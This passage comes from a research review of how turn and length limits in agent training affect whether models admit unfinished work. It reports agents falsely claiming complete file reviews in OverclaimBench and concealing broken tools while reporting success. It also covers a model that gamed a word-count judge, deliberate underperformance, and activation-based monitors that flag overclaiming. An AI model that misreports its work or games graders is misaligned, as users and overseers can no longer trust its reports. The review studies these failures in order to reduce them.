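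Reminders can also get agents to submit in time. In *Training the Whole Agent*, a separate model designs tools and automatic messages for an agent during the agent's training. One message warns the agent when it has 30, 12 and 5 turns left, and similar warnings appear when it is running low on context. Another message appears when the agent has made the same call and received the same result in three turns. Together with feedback on failed tests and a tool for preparing patches, these messages raised the share of successful runs by 5.6% and the share of runs usable for training by 7.4%, both relative to the previous version.

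This follows Pardo and colleagues' advice to include the remaining time in the agent's input. It also deals with some loops while the run can still recover. But the agent seems to depend on this help. Removing the final set of tools and messages after training lowered its scores on three tests by 4.7 to 7.7 points, so developers need to keep them.

Training can also make runs longer, so a limit that was generous at first may become tight. In *Singularity-Bench*, a model trained by Claude Opus 5 took 29.6 turns per task, up from 19.4 before training. For a model trained by Claude Opus 5.5, the share of runs longer than 60 turns rose from 2.7% to 12.6%. Under a limit of 600 seconds, the untrained model never timed out, while most trained versions timed out between 4 and 22 times. The version that solved the most tasks, 50 out of 73, had 17 timeouts, so longer runs were not necessarily worse.

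A context limit that is much too tight can ruin training. Nong and colleagues compared limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. With the lower limit, many responses were cut off, and then their length and the number of tool calls fell sharply. The agent trained with the lower limit gave a valid answer in only 67% of its runs, compared with 99.9% for the agent trained with the higher limit. Its accuracy on XBench, a test of web research, was 22.8%, compared with 59.8% for the other agent.

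This differs from the mathematics experiments, in which models under a tight limit learned to finish sooner. A mathematics model can often shorten its explanation and keep the solution. A search agent that stops early may not have the information it needs, so shorter runs don't bring reward either.

Starting with too high a turn limit can also waste training. As Tai and colleagues raised the limit from 25 to 50 and then 75, their agent's average number of tool calls grew from 14.3 to 21.7. In a separate run that started with a limit of 75, accuracy was no better early on and then declined. Incorrect runs used more tool calls than correct ones throughout the main training run, so a weak agent with a high limit uses much of its computing time on failed searches.

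Some long searches succeed. On one test of image-based research, Tai and colleagues report scores of 42.3% with 75 turns and 35.7% with 50. Part of the gap may come from access to published answers, which they blocked in the formal 50-turn evaluation but may not have blocked in the 75-turn one.

### When a run is long because the agent has lost information

Long runs often exceed what a model can read at once, so the software deletes or summarises older material. An agent may then search again for something it has already found. *ECHO* (2026), which studies memory for search agents, finds that summaries allow longer runs but also lead to more turns, longer responses and more generation time.

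Nong and colleagues' method keeps the agent's reasoning but only the five most recent tool results. To measure how much information this loses, they examined 55 runs in which a deleted result had contained evidence for the answer. In 44 of them, the agent had already recorded that evidence in its reasoning. The other 11 runs all had more than 40 tool calls, and they made up about a third of the examined runs of that length. Losing evidence may have made these runs longer, or longer runs may have had more evidence to lose.

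Deleting old results still helped overall, raising accuracy on XBench to 59.8%, from 49.6% when the agent kept everything. The agent also made more tool calls, 54.9 per run instead of 29.5, and the higher accuracy suggests that many of the extra calls were useful. Repeated work is therefore a better sign of lost memory than the length of a run.

A penalty for long runs may make the agent stop sooner, but it can't bring back a deleted result, so the agent will answer without that evidence. Where the agent controls what is kept, as in Nong and colleagues' system, training could teach it to write down important findings before the software deletes them. If a separate program writes the summary and leaves out the crucial fact, the agent can't do this, and developers have to fix the summary. They can detect lost information by checking whether agents repeat searches soon after the software has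 removed or summarised the results.

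## Do these treatments teach a model to admit that it has not finished?

A model that is running out of tokens can guess an answer, carry on and risk the cutoff, or write that it has not finished. Most users would prefer an admission to a wrong answer, but training encourages the admission only if it earns more reward than guessing or carrying on.

### When admitting pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns w and an admission earns h. A guess that is right with probability s earns s + (1 − s)w on average, so admitting beats guessing only if

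h > s + (1 − s)w.

Most of the training described so far gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so w and h are both 0. The condition then becomes 0 > s, which is never true. If a wrong answer scores −1 and an admission still scores 0, admitting gives the higher expected reward when s is below one half. A larger penalty raises this threshold, which is λ/(1 + λ) when w = −λ. With a penalty of 9, admitting is better when the guess is less than 90% likely to be right.

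For a model to learn to admit that it has not finished, admitting must also earn more on average than carrying on. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an admission earns h, and a response that the limit cuts off earns u. If the model has a chance c of still reaching a correct answer in time, carrying on earns c + (1 − c)u on average, leaving aside wrong answers. When h and u are both 0, admitting never earns more than carrying on. A developer who penalises wrong answers but not cutoffs may therefore get fewer guesses and more overruns, without any more admissions. If u is −1 and h is still 0, admitting earns more once c falls below one half.

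### One admission in a group of eight

Masking and discarding set no explicit reward for an unfinished response, so their effect on admissions depends on the rest of the group. Suppose a group of eight responses has three correct answers, two wrong answers, two unfinished responses and one response that admits it has not finished, which earns 0. The table shows the advantages GRPO computes for this group. Masked responses count as wrong answers in the baseline. The estimate assumes that an unfinished response would have been right half the time, so its reward is 0.5 if wrong answers earn 0, and 0 if they earn −1.

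| Reward for a wrong answer | Treatment of unfinished responses | Wrong answer | Admission | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reward 0 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| 0 | Reward −1 | −0.16 | −0.16 | −1.44 |
| 0 | Mask | −0.77 | −0.77 | 0 |
| 0 | Discard | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 0 | Estimate | −1.15 | −1.15 | 0 |
| −1 | Reward −1 | −0.94 | +0.13 | −0.94 |
| −1 | Mask | −0.94 | +0.13 | 0 |
| −1 | Discard | −1.30 | −0.19 | 0 |
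| −1 | Estimate | −1.44 | −0.16 | −0.16 |

When wrong answers earn 0, a model that admits it has not finished gets the same negative advantage as one that answers wrongly, under every treatment. Guessing is therefore better than admitting, because a guess might be right. Masking, discarding and the estimate also make overrunning better than admitting. A penalty of −1 for unfinished responses makes admitting better than overrunning, but still worse than guessing.

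When wrong answers get −1, the admission gets a small positive advantage if the code gives unfinished responses −1 or masks them. Discarding unfinished responses makes that advantage slightly negative, because removing two bad outcomes from the baseline raises the average reward above the admission's reward.

These signs depend on the group. If most of the other responses are correct, the admission has a negative advantage under every treatment, as it should, because the model can solve that problem. *TruthRL* (2025) reports this difference when training with a reward of 0 for an admission and −1 for a wrong answer. Admissions became more frequent in groups with only wrong answers and admissions, and rarer in groups that also had a correct answer. When the reward had only two values, the model soon stopped admitting ignorance almost entirely.

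*KARL* (2026) found that a model learns about admitting ignorance mostly from groups of responses that contain only wrong answers and admissions. It links this to "abstention collapse", in which the model gives up on far too many questions.

### Training models to say "I don't know"

Telling a model that wrong answers are penalized is usually not enough to make it admit that it doesn't know. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave school mathematics problems to eleven models from 2024 and 2025, and told them that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points and "I don't know" would lose none. The models rarely took that option, and their error rates hardly changed with the penalty. DeepSeek-V3, for example, identified a question about salaries as ambiguous and wrote out "I don't know" as the safest answer, but then gave a wrong number.

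Mohamadi and colleagues then built the penalty into training, with a tight length limit. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A correct solution earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong solution earned −λ. A response that ran past 4,096 tokens or was in the wrong format earned −λ/2. They prompted the model to write "I don't know" if it could not find a clear answer within 4,000 tokens. Before training, 90% of responses to hard puzzles and 25% of responses to easy ones hit the length limit.

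With λ at 0, the model almost never answered "I don't know" and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ between 1 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, cutoffs became rare, and the model answered "I don't know" on roughly 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones. With λ at 20, it answered "I don't know" on every puzzle.

Many of these admissions probably replaced responses that would have hit the limit. But λ sets the penalties for both wrong answers and cutoffs, so the experiment can't separate their effects. "I don't know" could also mean either that the model was close to the limit or that the puzzle was too hard for it.

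The same rewards worked on competition mathematics, where Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model.

| Penalty λ | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the wrong answers and lowered correct answers by less than one point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 lowered wrong answers by only 2.5 points but correct answers by 19 points.

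Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with different penalties, stating the penalty that applied in each prompt. Its rate of "I don't know" answers rose with the stated penalty, but varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A single model may therefore not adapt well to users with different tolerances for error.

A developer can also change the reward for the admission itself. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (Mohamadi et al., 2026) varied this reward from −0.95 to 0.3, with −1 for a wrong answer, and found that it directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. By the inequality above, a model should answer whenever it is more than 2.5% sure if the reward for admitting is −0.95, but only when it is more than 65% sure if the reward is 0.3.

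### Giving up too early

A model that earns more reward by admitting failure than by guessing may also stop trying on problems it could solve. Mohamadi and colleagues measured this indirectly with the puzzle model trained with λ = 1. Each time it said "I don't know", they asked it again, up to 64 attempts in total. Its share of correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and its share of admissions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. The model eventually solved about four in five of the puzzles it had first given up on. Asking again is practical when a question is easy to repeat, but less so when each attempt is an agent's run of several hours.

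The problem can also be temporary. With λ at 10, the puzzle model said "I don't know" to 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only about 10% by step 300, so anyone who judged that reward by its first 80 steps would have rejected it.

Sometimes the model recovers much later or not at all. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that Che and colleagues saw stop answering within ten steps still got 94% to 97% of easy questions right when they forced it to answer. In a comparison run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones. Training on the hard questions had therefore caused it to refuse the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and took more than 6,000 steps to recover. The average reward can rise during such a collapse, because refusing everything earns 0, which is more than the model earned by answering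 everything. The reward curve therefore can't be relied on to reveal the collapse.

The size of the penalty that causes a collapse depends on the model's accuracy. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was right on about 70% of the school mathematics problems it answered. If all the problems were equally hard for it, the average reward for answering would turn negative once the penalty passed 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The model still answered with a penalty of about 3, but collapsed into claiming ignorance with a penalty of about 9. They suggest that training can make a model more accurate before it stops answering, which would explain why this one still answered at a penalty slightly above the threshold.

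Rewarding reports of failure too heavily can also produce false reports. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two models to judge whether programs were correct. The answer "correct" earned a fixed reward without any check, while "buggy" earned a reward only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. With a moderate reward for finding bugs, the models still recognised 79% and 78% of the correct programs after 100 steps. With a reward 50% larger, those shares fell to 45% and 52%, because the habit of answering "buggy" had spread to programs without bugs. A model rewarded too heavily for writing "not finished" might similarly write it about finished work.

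However, Bottman and Oblomkov found that it can help to start with a reward that favours honest answers. In a logic task, a model could claim without proof that a statement followed from given rules, or earn a reward by showing that it did not. One set of runs began with a reward given only for valid proofs, then switched to one that made unproved claims attractive. These models gave the honest answer in at least 67% of the relevant cases. In runs that used the second reward from the start, the rate fell to between 4% and 15%, then recovered to at most 47%.

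### Rewarding the report separately

In an easier version of this logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov examined ten models that had stopped giving the honest answer. A simple classifier, fitted to the original model's internal activations, could still distinguish statements that logically followed from statements that did not. The models evidently still represented this distinction, but their answers no longer reflected it. This suggests rewarding the work separately from an accurate account of it.

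Che and colleagues did this with a confidence report. The model has to answer every question and also give a probability c that the answer is right. With Y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

2Y + 1 − (Y − c)².

The developer decides only after training how confident the model must be for users to see its answer. The model can no longer refuse during training, so it can't learn to refuse everything.

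Without the reward for correctness, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports this truthfully averages 0.79. It could raise its score to 1 by answering everything wrong and reporting a confidence of zero. With the reward term 2Y, the same model averages 1.39, so failing deliberately would lower its score. In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. Che and colleagues used a trained classifier to read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they have not tested whether a written report would work as well.

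*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method of training a model to report on its own answers. The model first gives its normal answer, which earns its normal reward. It then writes a "confession" that lists what the answer should have achieved and whether it did. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty. A model that cheated in its answer keeps the reward for that answer even if it confesses.

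Training can still favor honesty when the judge makes mistakes, as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more often than false ones. Barak and colleagues expect this to be common because checking an admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for hidden ones.

One test of the idea used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences with an exact number of words, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences that were not 12 words long. As training went on, the judge became worse at catching failures in the answers, but the confessions, which the same judge graded, became more accurate and eventually reached nearly 100% accuracy.

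In later tests on other kinds of bad behaviour, confession training generally made models more likely to say that they had failed an objective. Results seemed to get worse on one test, which gives the model a reason to score badly on purpose. Most of those cases were borderline, because the model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say why.

Confessions are less reliable when the model is confused than when it has cheated on purpose, so an agent that forgot part of a task might not confess it. The model can also still write in its main answer that everything is done, in which case the confession doesn't help a user who reads only that answer.

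When a response hits a length limit, though, the code could still prompt the model for a confession, with a few hundred tokens reserved for it, so the model would not have to predict when it will run out of tokens. This resembles the forced answers described earlier, except that the model would describe the state of its work instead of giving a solution. Barak and colleagues don't report trying this.

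Agents can also earn partial credit for incomplete work. In *ProCredit* (2026), a program reruns a task's acceptance checks after every turn and rewards the agent for any increase in the share it passes. An agent that goes from two of five checks to three earns 0.2 for that turn. This helped Qwen3.5 models of three sizes complete more tasks, but it does not reward them for reporting their progress truthfully. An agent that passes three checks earns the same whether it claims to have passed three or five.

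We found no published work that rewards truthful progress reports, although doing so would be fairly simple when a program can measure progress. The program could compare the share of checks the agent says it passed with the share it actually passed. The agent would still need a reward for the progress itself, because otherwise it could earn the reward for truthfulness by doing nothing and reporting that.

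### What agents say when work is left undone

Current agents often misreport unfinished work even when no limit has stopped them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured this with a test called OverclaimBench. Agents had to review between 100 and 519 files, for instance to find security problems in a billing service or errors in mathematical proofs, and report how they had scoped the review. The test is very lenient, counting a file as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's context.

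Twelve models completed 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of them, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, meaning the agent either claimed to have read everything (52.8%) or did not disclose that it had not (27.5%).

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 17% | 19% | 64% |
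| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 33% | 8% | 58% |
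| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 18% | 9% | 74% |

These runs all ended on their own rather than being truncated, and Smyth and colleagues made sure the files fit in the models' context windows. For the eight proprietary models, the largest set of files took up at most 76% of the window, and the other four sets at most 27%. The agents could have read more of the files or said that they had not read them all. OverclaimBench therefore measures how agents report their work, not how they behave when they reach a length limit.

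Smyth and colleagues had planted serious defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 77%, but their users knew that the review might have missed defects.

The rates would probably be lower on ordinary tasks. Smyth and colleagues designed their scenarios to be demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates also come from only five scenarios and depend on a language model's judgement of whether each report disclosed the gap.

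Getting agents to do more of the work reduces misleading reports overall, even if the share of incomplete reviews that are reported misleadingly rises. In another experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either prohibited agents from delegating work to subagents or required them to do so. Requiring delegation raised the misleading share of incomplete reviews from 81% to 94%. But the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, so misleading reports fell from about 46% of all runs to about 30%. The 81% and 94% are hard to compare because delegation changed which reviews were incomplete, and accuracy among finished responses has the same problem when the set of finished responses changes.

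Other studies from 2026 also found false completion claims, but their figures are hard to compare. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding-agent sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.6% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour (not of all sessions). They also cite experiments in which agents with broken tools or missing files concealed the problem and reported success.

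*MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) used tasks of that kind to test a way to correct agents during a run. A classifier uses the agent's internal activations to estimate the risk that its report will overstate what it did. If the risk is high, the software prompts the agent to check its claims against the record of its actions. This cut false completion claims by 40.6% on average across the models tested, without retraining. The agents could therefore often report more accurately when prompted to check. The study doesn't cover agents that complete a task but fail to say so, and it excludes runs whose final report was incomplete.

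### Where the false claims might come from

One of two training-related explanations that Smyth and colleagues offer is that graders can't always tell real completion from a convincing summary. A report that admits a gap may then score lower than one that hides it, in which case training directly rewards the false claim. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed such graders for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions.

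The other possible explanation is that the training tasks may have been so easy that models finished whatever they reported as finished. Training would then always have rewarded claiming completion and achieving it equally, so it could not have taught the model which of the two mattered. The difference would appear only later, on long and tedious tasks where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation.

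The treatment of unfinished runs could matter in the second case. A run cut off by a limit has no final report, so penalising, masking or discarding it gives the model no practice in describing incomplete work. If nearly all the reports in training come from completed tasks, the model has few chances to learn that a report should depend on what it did.

A penalty for unfinished runs can also push agents to submit incomplete work too soon, as in the patches that Golubev and colleagues saw submitted "at any cost". But submitting poor work is different from lying about it. If the reward comes only from running tests, a failed patch gets the same reward whether or not the agent describes it as finished. Only a grader that reads the agent's report can directly reward a false description.

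Smyth and colleagues also cite research in which agents trained on short runs stopped early even when they could have continued. Mathematics models similarly keep their answers short after training with a tight limit. Stopping early might explain why so many reviews were incomplete, but not why the agents failed to mention the unread files.

OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Nobody has tested the same models without this training, so it may still have had some effect. Noticing that a task is impossible may also be quite different from admitting to having skipped part of a task that is possible but tedious.

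### The missing experiment

We found no published experiment that varies the treatment of unfinished responses and measures how often the model admits to being unfinished. The comparisons by He and colleagues and in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* cover accuracy and length, but not admissions. Mohamadi and colleagues measured admissions, but changed two penalties at once.

An experiment to settle the question could start from one model and a length limit that leaves about a third of its responses unfinished. The prompt would state the limit and allow the model to end a response with "not finished". The model would probably need some fine-tuning first, because GRPO can't reinforce a statement that the model never makes. If the model wrote "not finished" in one response out of 20, a little over half the groups of 16 would contain at least one such response.

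The training runs would test each treatment of unfinished responses with a reward of 0 for wrong answers and again with a reward of −1. An admission would always earn 0. The code should subtract the group mean from each reward but not divide by the standard deviation, because dividing can cancel the effect of a penalty's size. Several runs of each combination would show how much the results vary by chance.

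Researchers would record correct answers, wrong answers, admissions and cutoffs as shares of all responses. They would also let the model continue from each admission with a much higher length limit. If the model soon reached the right answer, it had given up too early.

The inequality predicts that admissions will become rare under every treatment when wrong answers earn 0. When wrong answers earn −1, admissions should remain on problems that the model usually fails. Discarding unfinished responses should then turn some admissions into overruns on problems where the finished answers are mostly right.

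The last step would be to train agents in the same way and give them long tasks like those in OverclaimBench, with no limit to stop them. If false completion claims were more common after one treatment than another, the treatment would be part of the cause. Equal rates across treatments would make graders that reward convincing reports a more likely source.
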